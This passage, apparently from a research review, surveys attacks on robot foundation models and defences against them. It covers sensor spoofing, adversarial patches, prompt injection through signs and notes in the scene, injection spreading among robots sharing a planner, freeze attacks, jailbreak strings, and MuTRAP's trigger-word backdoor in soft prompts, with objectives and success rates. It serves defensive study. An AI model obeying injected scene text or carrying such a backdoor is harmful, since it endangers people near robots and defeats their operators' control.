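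An attacker can also interfere with the sensor or the light that reaches it. Liu, Guo and colleagues cite *Phantom Menace* as a direct study of physical sensor attacks on VLAs. Much of the other evidence comes from systems other than VLAs. *GhostImage* (2020) used visible light to attack camera-based image classifiers from a distance, without altering the objects they were meant to recognise. Infrared light would be easier to stop, because a filter can block it from reaching an ordinary camera's sensor.

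*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes an attack that projects false lane markings or obstacles onto the road. The camera records these correctly, and the driving model can respond as intended, so making the model less sensitive to strange patterns may not help. A projected cup or table edge might have a similar effect on a robot arm, but it could look wrong from a second camera.

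Sound can blur a camera's image in a controlled way by vibrating the camera's motion sensors. Electromagnetic interference can disrupt the camera's electronics and add patterned noise to the image. *See No Evil* (2025) considers both as ways to make an object-tracking system lose or confuse its targets, and assumes the attacker knows the model and how the camera responds. In *Siren Song* (2025), researchers used sound to disturb an extended-reality headset's estimate of its own position. Robots that rely on similar motion sensors might be vulnerable too, but neither study tested one.

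### False distances and joint readings

LiDAR sensors measure distance by timing reflected laser pulses. According to *GhostImage*, they are much easier to attack than cameras, because an attacker can send false pulses straight into the sensor without covering the real object. OpenVLA and π0 use ordinary colour images, so the patch experiments on these models provide no evidence about attacks on LiDAR or depth cameras.

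*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested false laser scans on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot controlled by a language model. Software grouped 360 distance readings into eight directions and described each direction as clear or close. It added these descriptions to the model's standing instructions, and the model chose whether to move forward, turn or stop.

Dorzhiev tried three false scans, 30 times each, on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An invented obstacle in front made the robot turn left, and obstacles on every side made it stop. The robot also stopped when the scan showed a clear path ahead but obstacles in the other seven directions. All 90 runs had the intended effect.

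This attack targeted the robot's internal messages and did not interfere with the laser itself. Dorzhiev assumes that the attacker can publish messages on the robot's network. ROS 2, the widely used robot software in the test, has no authentication on that network by default. Dorzhiev acknowledges that the same attacker could also send false motor commands. False scans are harder to notice than false commands because the model makes the decision itself and the logs show an obstacle that seems to justify it. Authenticating messages would block this attack.

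Stopping is sensible when every reading shows an obstacle, so the 100% success rate is less surprising than it sounds. It still shows that the language model did not check the scan against other evidence. The result is little evidence of how a VLA would respond, because a VLA processes images and joint positions directly, without a written description.

False joint readings can cause errors that ordinary feedback doesn't correct. Suppose a joint is at angle q but an attacker adds b to the reading, so the controller receives q + b. The controller moves the joint until the reading matches its target, q\*, which leaves the joint at

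$$q = q^{*} - b$$

If an arm is reaching 70 cm, a one-degree error in its shoulder-angle reading would put the gripper about 12 mm off target, and the controller would register no error. A VLA might detect the miss through its camera, but it would also receive the false reading as an input, and no one seems to have measured which input would affect its actions more.

Liu, Guo and colleagues survey four attacks on state information, including RIPA and the State Backdoor, which uses a real starting pose as a trigger. They describe no test of false joint readings sent to an unpoisoned VLA during operation. They consider this kind of attack important because false information can mislead a robot that is correctly following its instructions. If the recorded position of a cup is wrong, the robot can reach for the wrong place even if no one has changed the request.

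### Defences

Simple image filters offer little protection against the newer patches. In simulations by Wang, Han and colleagues, JPEG compression reduced the average failure rate only from 81.0% to 79.2%, and blurring only to 80.2%. Even with the strongest compression Han and colleagues tried, DURA made OpenVLA fail in 90% of runs and π0-FAST in all of them.

In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on images that contain attacks. Xu, Koh and colleagues did this for OpenVLA's image encoder, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. With f_0 for the original encoder and f for the new one, training minimises

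$$\alpha\left\|f(x)-f_0(x)\right\|^2 + (1-\alpha)\left\|f(\tilde{x})-f_0(x)\right\|^2$$

The first term keeps the features of clean images close to their original values. The second trains the encoder to produce almost the same features when a patch is present. α sets the balance between them. The researchers kept changing the patch during training so that the encoder would learn to ignore more than one pattern.

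| Patch | Failure rate before training | Failure rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% |
| Older attack on all actions | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| Older attack on arm position | 97.4% | 61.4% |

The trained encoder almost eliminated the effect of random noise with little loss of normal performance. It also helped against two attacks it hadn't been trained on. But OpenVLA still failed about two-thirds of runs with an EDPA patch, and 91.2% on the longest tasks. The main results also don't show how well the encoder works against patches recomputed for it, which a determined attacker would use.

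Wang, Xu and Li compare the camera with the joint readings. Their method uses the joint angles, the shape of the robot and the camera's known position to calculate where the arm should appear. It then finds where the encoder's features look most like a robot. If p_k is the position of image region k, w_k is the share of robot-like evidence there, and A is the area where the arm should be, the disagreement is

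$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k \,\min_{j \in A}\left\|p_k - p_j\right\|^2}$$

Suppose 90% of the evidence lies on the real arm and 10% on a patch 100 pixels away. D is then √(0.1 × 100²), or about 32 pixels. If D exceeds a set threshold, the method finds the image regions that contribute most to D and stops the encoder from using them, a few at a time. The method needs no attack examples or further training.

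Wang, Xu and Li tested the method in simulation on OpenVLA and π0 and on a real WidowX arm. They report that it detects patches more accurately than existing methods and improves task success under attack. They also tried two attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, one that preserved the robot's normal features and one that kept D small. Both did less damage than the original patches. These tests provide stronger evidence than testing the original patches alone, but other attackers may find better ways to cause errors while avoiding detection.

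The method depends on patches disturbing the model's view of the robot, so a patch that mainly disturbs its view of a cup might leave D low. The attacks Wang, Xu and Li list do not include DURA or OAPA. The method also assumes that the joint readings are correct. If they were false, the calculated position of the arm would be wrong, and the method might detect the disagreement but hide the real arm from the model.

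Using several cameras can help defend against a patch that appears in only one view or looks different in each. Xu, Koh and colleagues found that EDPA was less effective against OpenVLA-OFT and π0, which also use a wrist camera, than against single-camera OpenVLA. They suggest that the extra view helped, but the models differ in other ways. For example, π0 was pretrained on wrist images, while OpenVLA-OFT received them only during fine-tuning.

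OAPA shows that using two cameras isn't enough by itself to prevent an attack. It cut π0's success rate from 93.0% to 24.3% with a single square drawn correctly in both views. None of these experiments varied the number of cameras while keeping the model and its training the same, so the benefit of another view is still unmeasured.

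## Attacks through instructions and text in the scene

An adversarial patch makes a model misread its surroundings, but words can misdirect a robot even when it reads them correctly, because it must also decide which instructions to obey. It may carry out a harmful request from an authorised user or someone posing as one. It may also treat a sign, label or message as a command, even though the writer had no authority to give one.

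### Harmful requests

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, mostly in conversation, where a refusal in words is enough. A robot's planner must also leave the harmful action out of its plan. In 2024 Hangtao Zhang and colleagues used a set of attacks called BadRobot on robots run by language models, and showed that a model may refuse a request in words and still output the commands to carry it out.

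Rewording a harmful request also prevents some refusals. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, tested the vision-language model Qwen3-VL in a simulated home. It complied with 29% of plainly worded harmful requests, and with 63% after an automated method called RoboPAIR reworded them. A safety check therefore has to examine the planned actions as well as the reply.

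### Signs that become commands

Treating text from the surroundings as a user's instruction is called prompt injection. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, describe a robot's planner as a function that produces a plan A:

$$A = f(p,\, u,\, v)$$

Here p is the developer's standing instructions, u is the user's request and v is the camera image. An attacker who adds text w to the scene changes v to v ⊕ w, and succeeds if the new plan follows w instead of u. The model receives w as pixels, like the rest of the image, with no record of who put it there. Printed text placed in the camera's view may be enough. The attacker doesn't need the access to training data that a trigger word requires, or the computed pattern that a patch requires.

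The experiments below all used language or vision-language models as planners. The planner writes a list of steps or picks a high-level action, and separate software turns that into movement.

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a printed note could change a robot's plan. The researchers photographed a robot arm's workspace from above, with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a note below the baskets. The note contained either one of 20 attacks or a harmless "Have a nice day!" The planner was told to choose a fruit and put it in the blue basket. The researchers ran every combination of note, three layouts and three wordings of the command ten times on each of three models, for 5,670 trials. An attack succeeded if the planned item and basket matched the note's instructions.

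The ranges in the table cover the three wordings of the command.

| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic label, such as a drop-off point | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 0–20% | 0–38% | 0–6% |
| Notice in the name of an operator, the system or safety | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |
| Direct contradiction of the command | 20–40% | 23–47% | 5–9% |
| All 20 attacks | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
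| Harmless note | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The harmless note never diverted a planner, so the wording mattered, not just the presence of a note on the table. Generic labels also failed. The most effective notes appeared to come from someone with authority to give orders.

Some attacks were easier when the user's command spelled out the task. For example, notes with a new sorting rule worked only when the command already contained one. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives the note something to overwrite.

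They also searched each planner's written explanation for references to the note. Of the successful attacks, 99.9% came with such a reference, so the success rate splits into two parts:

$$P(\text{success}) \approx P(\text{mention}) \times P(\text{comply} \mid \text{mention})$$

GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of trials and complied in 76.7% of those, or 27% of all trials. Gemini mentioned it more often (52.1%) but complied in a smaller share of those trials (56.4%). Qwen had the lowest rates, at 24.2% and 20.7%. The researchers treat a mention as a sign that the model noticed the note, but GPT-4o gave terse explanations and may have read some notes without mentioning them. The compliance rates are firmer evidence, and they show that these models often followed a note they had identified as contradicting their user.

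The study tested the planners only on still photographs, so no robot arm moved. The number of trials also overstates the variety of the evidence, because each model was tested on only 180 distinct attack situations. The ten repeats were mostly near-copies, since the researchers used the models' least random setting.

### Searching for a better sign

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used software to search for effective signs. First, a language model proposes short phrases, tests them on the target model and uses the results to propose others. A second search then chooses the phrase and its colours together. With π for those choices, g for the function that draws the sign into image I_i, and y_i for the output the attacker wants, it looks for

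$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f\left(p,\, g(I_i;\, \pi)\right) = y_i\right]$$

The sum counts the images in which the sign works, so the search favours signs that work from many views. The attacker needs to query the model but does not need access to its weights. However, Burbano and colleagues assume the attacker knows the developer's standing instructions, p, which an outsider might not know.

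They tested two models on three simulated or recorded tasks and a small robot car. In the first task, a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing. In the second, a drone had to find a particular police car, and the attacker put misleading lettering on a civilian one. In the third, a car had to decide how to drive, for example when pedestrians were on a crossing. The table gives results for images that the researchers had not used in the search.

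| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5 8B, no sign | InternVL2.5 8B, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

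Burbano and colleagues report success rates of up to 93%, but that is a best case. On the police-car task, the attack on InternVL succeeded 92.5% of the time with the images used to design the sign, but only 66.5% with new ones. InternVL also gave the attacker's preferred driving decision a third of the time with no attack, and the sign raised that rate by only 18 points.

For the robot car, the researchers printed the signs and photographed them with the car's own camera in different lighting. The percentages count the model's commands for those photographs, not collisions. The trials without an attack used no sign, rather than a harmless one. A separate test on the landing task partly makes up for this by varying the wording and colours. With GPT-4o, a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time, well-chosen phrases in plain colours 25.5%, and the full method 72.8%.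 The wording mattered most, but the large effect of colour suggests that *CHAI* also exploits quirks in the model's perception.

One test carried out the decisions in a flight simulator. A drone choosing between two roofs always landed on the clear one until the researchers put a sign on the other, which was strewn with debris. The drone then landed on the debris-strewn roof in 92% of runs.

GPT-4o's explanations often still mentioned the danger. In one robot-car trial, the explanation described the vehicle ahead and the risk of hitting it, but cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to go on. Translating a driving sign into Chinese or Spanish also worked, which could make an attack less obvious to passers-by.

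Some of these signs contain false statements rather than commands. The lettering on the civilian car led the model to misidentify it as the one the police had asked for. A robot that ignored every command on a sign could still make that mistake.

### Text on the walls of a simulated home

Li, Kang and colleagues tested a much wider range of harmful instructions. Their attack, Shawshank, uses one language model to write a short instruction and another to predict how a robot would respond. It revises the wording up to ten times, then suggests where to put the text. The researchers built 3,957 harmful instructions from 544 scenes in AI2-THOR, a household simulator. About three-quarters involved breaking things or hurting people or animals. The researchers also designed a second set of signs to stop the robot from doing ordinary tasks.

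| Model | Harmful text succeeded | Ordinary tasks planned correctly, no attack | Ordinary tasks planned correctly, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 75% | 60% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 25% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 32% | 12% | 10% |
| GLM-4.5 | 30% | 23% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 22% | 14% |

The less vulnerable models also planned poorly, so some may have failed to carry out the attack for the same reason they failed at ordinary tasks.

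These success rates are best read as upper bounds for attacks in a real room. The researchers pasted the text digitally onto simulator images, which avoids glare, awkward angles and distance. GPT-4o classified each response as harmful or not. In the harmful-text attack, as they define it, the user gives no instruction, so the text, unlike the notes on the sorting table, had no competing request to override.

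Qwen3-VL was more likely to comply with the same harmful instructions when they appeared as text in the scene than when they came in the user's request. Plainly worded instructions succeeded 29% of the time as requests and 57% as text in the scene, while versions rewritten by Shawshank succeeded 46% and 75% of the time. Safety training on users' requests evidently gave less protection against text in pictures. Among existing safeguards, Qwen3Guard reduced the 75% success rate to 52%, and SAP reduced it to 65%.

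### Injection that spreads between robots

Several robots may share one planner, so injected text can reach robots that never saw it. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) studied this in *When Prompts Control Robots* using LLaMAR, in which a language model plans for a whole team of robots, in a simulated kitchen. They used GPT-4o-mini and ran each attack condition five times. The system couldn't read signs, so they inserted the attack text directly into a robot's list of observations. Their rates are therefore upper bounds for text that a camera would have to capture.

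They began with one robot, which had to put food in the fridge while the injected text told it to break a mug and an egg. The robot completed 20% of the attacker's steps when a bare instruction appeared among its observations. It completed 70% when the same request was disguised as a notice about contamination, slightly more than the 60% when that notice was inserted into the task itself. For text that arrived as an observation, the average across three persuasive wordings fell from 63% to 15% when the attack required a chain of four dependent steps.

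With two robots, Alice and Bob, the planner received both sets of observations in one prompt and chose both robots' actions in one reply. Bob carried out some of the attack in all five runs when only Alice's observations contained the notice, but Alice never did when only Bob's contained it. In a team of three, text given to the first robot affected each of the other two in three of five runs, while text given to the last robot affected neither of the others.

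The robot that received the notice could also appear harmless. Alice averaged 0.6 harmful actions per run and Bob 2.0. In three of the five runs the team still put all the food away, so someone who checked only whether the job was finished would have missed the attack. Checking only the robot that broke the mug would have led them to blame the wrong input.

Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the one-way spread to the order of the prompt, in which Alice always came first. They argue that the model has already selected Alice's action before it processes the text given to Bob. But a language model processes the whole prompt before it generates a reply, so that can't be the full explanation. They also never swapped the robots' positions. Their advice to put robots that handle untrusted text last in the prompt needs more testing before anyone relies on it.

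Giving each robot its own model call worked better. In a repeat of the Alice experiment, Bob joined in during three of five runs with a shared call and none with separate calls. Alice still obeyed the notice herself, so the team completed half of the attacker's steps, down from 90%. The robots still shared a task list and a memory, so separate calls didn't block every attack. After trying 11 other wordings, the researchers found one that spread through the shared memory and led Bob to break the egg in one of five runs.

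### What is known about VLAs

None of these experiments tested a VLA that turns images directly into movement. In the closest work that Samarakoon and colleagues cite, Eliot Jones and colleagues (2025) adapted jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to defeat a language model's safety training, to take control of VLA-driven robots. That attack changes the robot's instruction, so it provides little evidence about whether a VLA would obey a sign on a wall.

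A VLA might be harder to redirect this way. It is trained on robot data to follow the instruction field, and that data probably contains few examples in which the right movement depends on written orders in the scene. But many robots combine both kinds of model. In π0.7, a separate network uses the camera images to write the next subtask for the VLA. If a sign changed that subtask, the VLA would receive the attacker's goal as an instruction, which it is trained to follow. Nobody appears to have measured how often this would work.

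### Why robots can't ignore all text

The simplest defence is to stop the planner from using any text in the scene. Samarakoon and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In one, they told the planner to ignore scene text, and in the other, they used software to find and cover it. They also tried a second model call that compares the plan with the user's command and corrects the plan. The table shows how often attacks still succeeded.

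| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Tell the planner to ignore scene text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Check the plan in a second call | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Cover all text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Covering the text stopped every attack, and none of the defences harmed normal performance. But the test task, sorting plastic fruit, doesn't require reading. A robot that fetches medicine has to read the label, and a delivery robot has to notice a sign saying that a corridor is closed. Burbano and colleagues give the example of road workers who direct traffic with handheld signs. An autonomous car can't know every worker in advance, so accepting signs only from authenticated people would fail on a public street.

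Chang and colleagues tested whether defences against misleading text also make a model ignore useful notices. They used an image-editing program run by GPT-4o rather than a robot. Without a defence, the program followed 7.8% of the misleading texts and 55.9% of the useful ones, such as a copyright warning. A filter that removed all embedded instructions reduced both figures to zero. In their comparison of undefended models, GPT-5 also ignored most of the useful notices, following only 3.7% of them and none of the misleading text.

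Their alternative uses three model calls. The first copies any text and symbols in the image. The second compares them with the user's request and safety rules for the setting, then labels them useful or misleading. The third writes the plan. With this system, the image editor followed 1.1% of misleading texts and 99.0% of useful ones. When the researchers made the injected text more forceful or deceptive, the system still followed at most 5.3% of the misleading texts and at least 80.7% of the useful ones. The system needs two extra calls for every plan, which may make it too slow for driving.

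The three-call system also worked in individual physical demonstrations. In one, a user asked a small robot arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, but there was a handwritten warning that its paint was wet. The ordinary GPT-4o planner moved the toy anyway, while the three-call system raised an alert. In another, words on a nearby artwork made the ordinary planner refuse a legitimate request, but the three-call system ignored them. These demonstrations had too few trials to give a success rate.

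If the second call labels a text useful, the planner sets aside the user's request and follows the text alone, so one wrong judgement could give an attacker control of the whole task. A safer design would let a warning sign make the robot stop or ask its user, but never give it a new task. An attacker could still halt the robot with false warnings, though that is usually less dangerous than choosing what it does next.

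### Limiting what each source may change

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) moves decisions about authority out of the language model. Before the robot starts, software turns the user's request into a structured mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, places and limits. The user confirms the mission, and a digital signature makes any change to it detectable. Each piece of information that reaches the planner is also labeled with its source, and fixed rules specify what each source may change.

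| Source | What it may change |
|---|---|
| Authenticated operator | The mission, including its destination and objects |
| Authorised supervisor | Approval for exceptional or high-risk actions |
| Trusted sensors | The robot's recorded state, such as its position |
| Text seen by the camera, speech nearby, retrieved documents | Nothing in the mission |
| The planner | Nothing in the mission; it can only propose actions |

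For mission M, let Π_M(s, t) be the set of actions it permits when the robot is in state s at time t, and let S(s, a) equal 1 when a separate safety check accepts action a. The robot acts only if

$$a \in \Pi_M(s, t) \quad \text{and} \quad S(s, a) = 1$$

Suppose a hospital robot has a signed mission to take medicine to Station 101, and a notice on the way redirects all deliveries to Station 103. The route to 103 may be safe, so a safety check alone would allow the change. *AuthGuard-R* blocks it because camera input isn't allowed to change the destination. The robot can then stop and ask, and the operator can sign a new mission if the notice is genuine.

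Chepuri and Srivastava tested the system with 120 attacks on each of two language models, supplying the injected text directly to the planner. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the injected text in 23 attacks and Qwen2.5 7B in 86. The gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. In a separate test, it blocked 11 hand-made violations that a safety check alone had allowed, and accepted seven legitimate actions.

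The 109 rejections mainly confirm that the software applies its rules correctly, because the gate is designed to reject any action outside the signed mission. Writing the right mission is harder. In one early trial, the mission failed to require a low battery before the robot returned to base, so the gate allowed an injected message to send the robot back. Seven legitimate actions are too few to show how often the gate would obstruct normal work. Even if they were a random sample, seven acceptances would be consistent with a true rejection rate as high as one in three. The tests used neither a simulator nor a robot, so they don't show how often a working robot would have to stop for a new signature.

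A signed mission gives less protection when it leaves the planner a choice. If a drone's mission is to land on any safe roof, it is authorised to land on either roof in the *CHAI* simulation. A false sign can then change which roof the planner classifies as safe without changing the mission. The authorisation gate would accept the landing, and the drone would depend on a safety check that looks for debris and people without relying on the sign.

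## Attacks on the path from model output to movement

The attacks described so far mostly mislead or alter the model so that it outputs the wrong action. An attacker can also change a correct action after the model outputs it and before it reaches the motors. A check placed close to the motors can catch bad actions from both kinds of attack.

### From chunk to motor

A VLA's output passes through several programs before the robot moves. OpenVLA, for example, outputs a bin number for each dimension of movement, and software converts that number into a distance or an angle using ranges measured from the training data. Those ranges are stored in a settings file that comes with the checkpoint. In principle, someone who doubled them would roughly double every movement without changing the weights.

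If the model runs on a separate computer, the action chunk crosses a network to reach the robot. On the robot, middleware such as ROS 2 carries commands from the software that calculates joint angles to the low-level controller.

| Stage | What an attacker could change | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to physical values | The ranges that set the size of each movement | Write access to the checkpoint's settings |
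| Network between model and robot | Whole chunks, their order or their timing | A position on the connection, or the service's credentials |
| Conversion to joint targets | The recorded dimensions of the arm, or the targets | Write access to the robot's computer |
| Middleware | Single commands, including stop commands | Access to the robot's internal network |
| Low-level controller | Targets, controller settings and built-in limits | Control of the computer or firmware that runs it |

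Digital signatures can protect the messages in transit, but each message also needs a timestamp or sequence number. Otherwise an attacker could record a genuine chunk and resend it a minute later, when the cup is no longer there.

Researchers have paid little attention to these links. In the catalogue by Liu, Guo and colleagues, only 6 of 58 attacks and 2 of 61 defences concern middleware, networks or outside services. The catalogue cites work showing that ROS 2's optional security features can still leave weaknesses in stored keys and configuration. It lists 29 attacks and 46 defences for the action interface, but many of those attacks reach the actions through a prompt or training data, as SilentDrift does, so the attack count is a poor measure of how often researchers have intercepted commands.

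### Moving on old images

The longer a robot follows one chunk, the further it can move before the model reacts to a change. Let n be the number of actions the robot carries out from each chunk, f the number of actions per second, v the speed of the tool, and ℓ the delay between taking an image and starting the chunk based on it. If something changes just after the camera takes an image, the tool can travel

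$$d = v\left(\frac{n}{f} + \ell\right)$$

before the model's response begins. As an example, take 50 actions at 50 per second and a tool moving at 0.25 m/s. The chunk lasts one second, so even with no delay the tool travels 25 cm. The last column below adds an invented delay of 0.1 seconds.

| Actions carried out | Duration | Distance with no delay | Distance with a 0.1-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
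| 50 | 1.0 s | 25 cm | 27.5 cm |
| 25 | 0.5 s | 12.5 cm | 15 cm |
| 15 | 0.3 s | 7.5 cm | 10 cm |

π0.7 carries out 15 or 25 actions from each chunk, which limits the distance to about half of the 25 cm or less. Somebody who altered one chunk in transit would control the arm for that long, and the low-level controller would follow the false targets as faithfully as real ones.

While the arm carries out a chunk, the model is working from old images, but a force sensor or collision detector can still stop the arm partway through. Chunks also let a safety program check the next half-second of movement before the arm starts it.

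### Making the robot freeze

*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack meant to stop a robot from moving at all, whatever its user asks for. Models that output actions as tokens can express inaction with a particular token, such as OpenVLA's "do nothing" token or the token that ends SpatialVLA's sequence of actions. The attack alters the camera image to make that token as likely as possible.

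The attacker can read the model's weights and change the image, but doesn't know what instruction the user will give. The altered image therefore has to work with many instructions. In simplified form, with x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and p_i for one of 20 sample instructions, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{20}\ \max_{q \in \mathrm{Syn}(p_i)} \left[-\log \Pr(\text{freeze} \mid x', q)\right]$$

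Syn(p_i) is the set of rewordings of instruction p_i that use synonyms. The inner step swaps words to find versions that make the model less likely to freeze, and the outer step adjusts the image until those versions freeze it too. Some of the rewordings are nonsense. In one, an instruction to put a bowl on a scale became an instruction to put it on a "see cable car". The limit ε allowed each colour value in the image to change by at most 4 in a range of 0 to 255.

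The table shows the share of altered images that put each model into what Wang, Li and colleagues call a consistent paralysis state, averaged over four LIBERO groups.

| Model | Random noise | Image computed for one instruction | For 20 instructions | For 20 instructions and their rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 0% | 20.1% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| OpenVLA | 8.3% | 17.0% | 93.4% | 95.4% |
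| π0 | 0% | 2.5% | 49.1% | 59.8% |

The full attack averages 76.2% across the three models. Most of the improvement comes from using 20 instructions, and the search for rewordings adds only 2 to 11 points. (Wang, Li and colleagues describe π0 as having an end token. The original π0 has no such token, so they presumably tested π0-FAST.)

These percentages describe the models' responses to altered images from LIBERO's data. Wang, Li and colleagues report no test on a real robot and don't say how long a robot would stay frozen. The attack changes pixels across the whole image, so an attacker would need access to the video feed and couldn't use a printed patch.

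A freeze will probably last because a motionless arm leaves the camera's view unchanged, whereas a wrong movement shifts the view and can spoil the attack. A Franka arm stopped whenever a DURA patch was in view, which fits this explanation, though it started again as soon as the patch was gone.

A frozen arm does not exceed any speed, force or workspace limit, and a person nearby may think it is waiting or has finished. A timer could raise an alarm when a task makes no progress, but somebody would still have to decide what the robot should do next. *Open questions in physical AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, points out that stopping can itself be dangerous, for example when an arm is holding something hot or a drone is in the air.

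### Text that selects actions

The jailbreaks that Jones and colleagues adapted to VLAs work through the user's instruction. The attacker searches for a string of added text that makes a chosen action more likely. With o for the camera image, u for the user's instruction, w for the added text and a† for the action the attacker wants, the search looks for

$$\max_{w}\ \log \pi_\theta\left(a^\dagger \mid o,\, u \oplus w\right)$$

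Jones and colleagues found that text supplied once, at the start of a task, could steer commonly used VLAs to any action in their range, and that the effect often lasted as the robot moved. A filter for harmful requests may miss such text, because the text only has to make certain output numbers more likely and doesn't have to mention harm or even make sense.

An attacker who can force a wide range of single actions still can't necessarily make the robot carry out a task. To pick up a knife, a robot needs a long series of actions that fit what its cameras show, and a string computed for one starting image can't account for all the images that follow. Making the arm hit something is much easier.

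### Ordinary intrusion

Someone who breaks into the robot's computer can bypass the model. In August 2026, security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed flaws in the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity agency, a nearby attacker could gain full control through Bluetooth without pairing or a password. The flaw affects the G1 EDU with firmware up to version 1.5.2. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the intruder could reach the computer that controls the robot's walking.

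*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme as saying that an intruder could then, among other things, change the movement software and turn off collision detection on a robot that weighs about 41 kg. In a test with two robots in the same room, Laflamme also showed that one hacked G1 could attack another within Bluetooth range.

Unitree fixed the cloud service part of the problem in July, before the disclosure. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that a firmware update on 1 September is said to block the rest, although Laflamme has not checked it.

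These attacks don't require a weakness in the foundation model, because the intruder can replace its output. Even a VLA that perfectly resisted patches and injected text would not stop them. Laflamme also lists swapping or backdooring the onboard AI models among the possible effects, so a brief intrusion could leave behind a tampered checkpoint.

### Limits on movement

A limit on speed or force works the same way whether the bad action came from poisoned data, a patch or a false network message. Let A(x) be the set of actions allowed when the robot is in state x. One simple kind of safety program replaces the requested action a with the nearest allowed one:

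$$a' = \arg\min_{b \in A(x)} \|b - a\|$$

At 50 actions a second, a speed limit of 0.25 m/s allows steps of up to 5 mm. If the model outputs a 12 mm step, the robot moves 5 mm. A(x) can also include workspace bounds, so that the arm stops short of a wall or an area where people stand.

*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) describes such a check as a final layer that developers can add to existing models. The researchers report consistently safe execution on a range of tasks, with at most a small loss of performance. They acknowledge that an expert has to write the constraints for each task and robot, which can be demanding.

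One alternative is to train the model to behave safely. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that this can't replace an outside check, because when the model responds badly to a hazard it wasn't trained for, nothing stops its decision from reaching the motors. The argument is even stronger for a backdoored model, which an attacker has trained to misbehave.

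Outside checks can also fail. They depend on the recorded state x, so a false joint reading could make a forbidden position look allowed. A check on individual steps also passes each extra millimetre that SilentDrift adds. Catching the accumulated error would require a trusted path for comparison, but VLAs are useful largely because nobody has to program such a path.

The G1 flaws show why it matters where collision detection runs. An intruder who controls the computer it runs on can turn it off. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) argues for protection that doesn't depend on the AI being right, such as zones around people that the arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake. A brake wired directly to the motors' power would still work after an intruder took over the robot's main computer.

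### A planner with a hidden command

Physical limits apply to a movement regardless of its purpose. A plan checker can evaluate that purpose if the robot writes out its plan first. Researchers at Binghamton University in New York built both an attack on robot planners and a checker meant to catch malicious plans. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) gives the example of a spoken request to cut an apple, which a language model turns into six steps: find the apple, put it on the cutting board, find the knife, grab it, and so on until the cut.

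The attack comes from Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*. They consider robots that share one language model on a central server. Each robot adapts the shared model with a soft prompt, a short series of learned numbers that goes in front of the user's request. If P is the soft prompt, x the request and F the shared model, the plan is

$$y = F(P \oplus x)$$

The attacker can't change F or the robot, but supplies P's training data or controls its training. Some training examples have a trigger word after the request and a harmful plan as the answer, so P learns to produce the harmful plan when the word is present and ordinary plans otherwise. The loss has the same two parts as for a poisoned VLA, but the poison affects only a small file specific to one robot or kind of work.

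Al Nahian and colleagues first used an open model's weights to search for effective trigger words. They then trained soft prompts for seven open models, with two triggers each, on 5,000 household examples. The attack success rate, which is the average share of the harmful steps that appeared in the plan, was between 97.3% and 100%. A plan that included finding and grabbing the knife but not cutting the hand would score two-thirds. With three harmful steps, an average of 97.3% means that between 91.9% and 97.3% of plans contained all of them. Without a trigger, harmful steps almost never appeared.

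The poisoned planners also did their ordinary work about as well as before, on average. In a household simulator, average success on six tasks rose slightly for all five models tested, for example from 68.8% to 70.7% for Llama 2. Results on individual tasks changed much more. Llama 2's success rate fell from 96.9% to 61.5% at working on a computer and rose from 4.7% to 50.8% at watching television, so retraining evidently changed more than the researchers intended.

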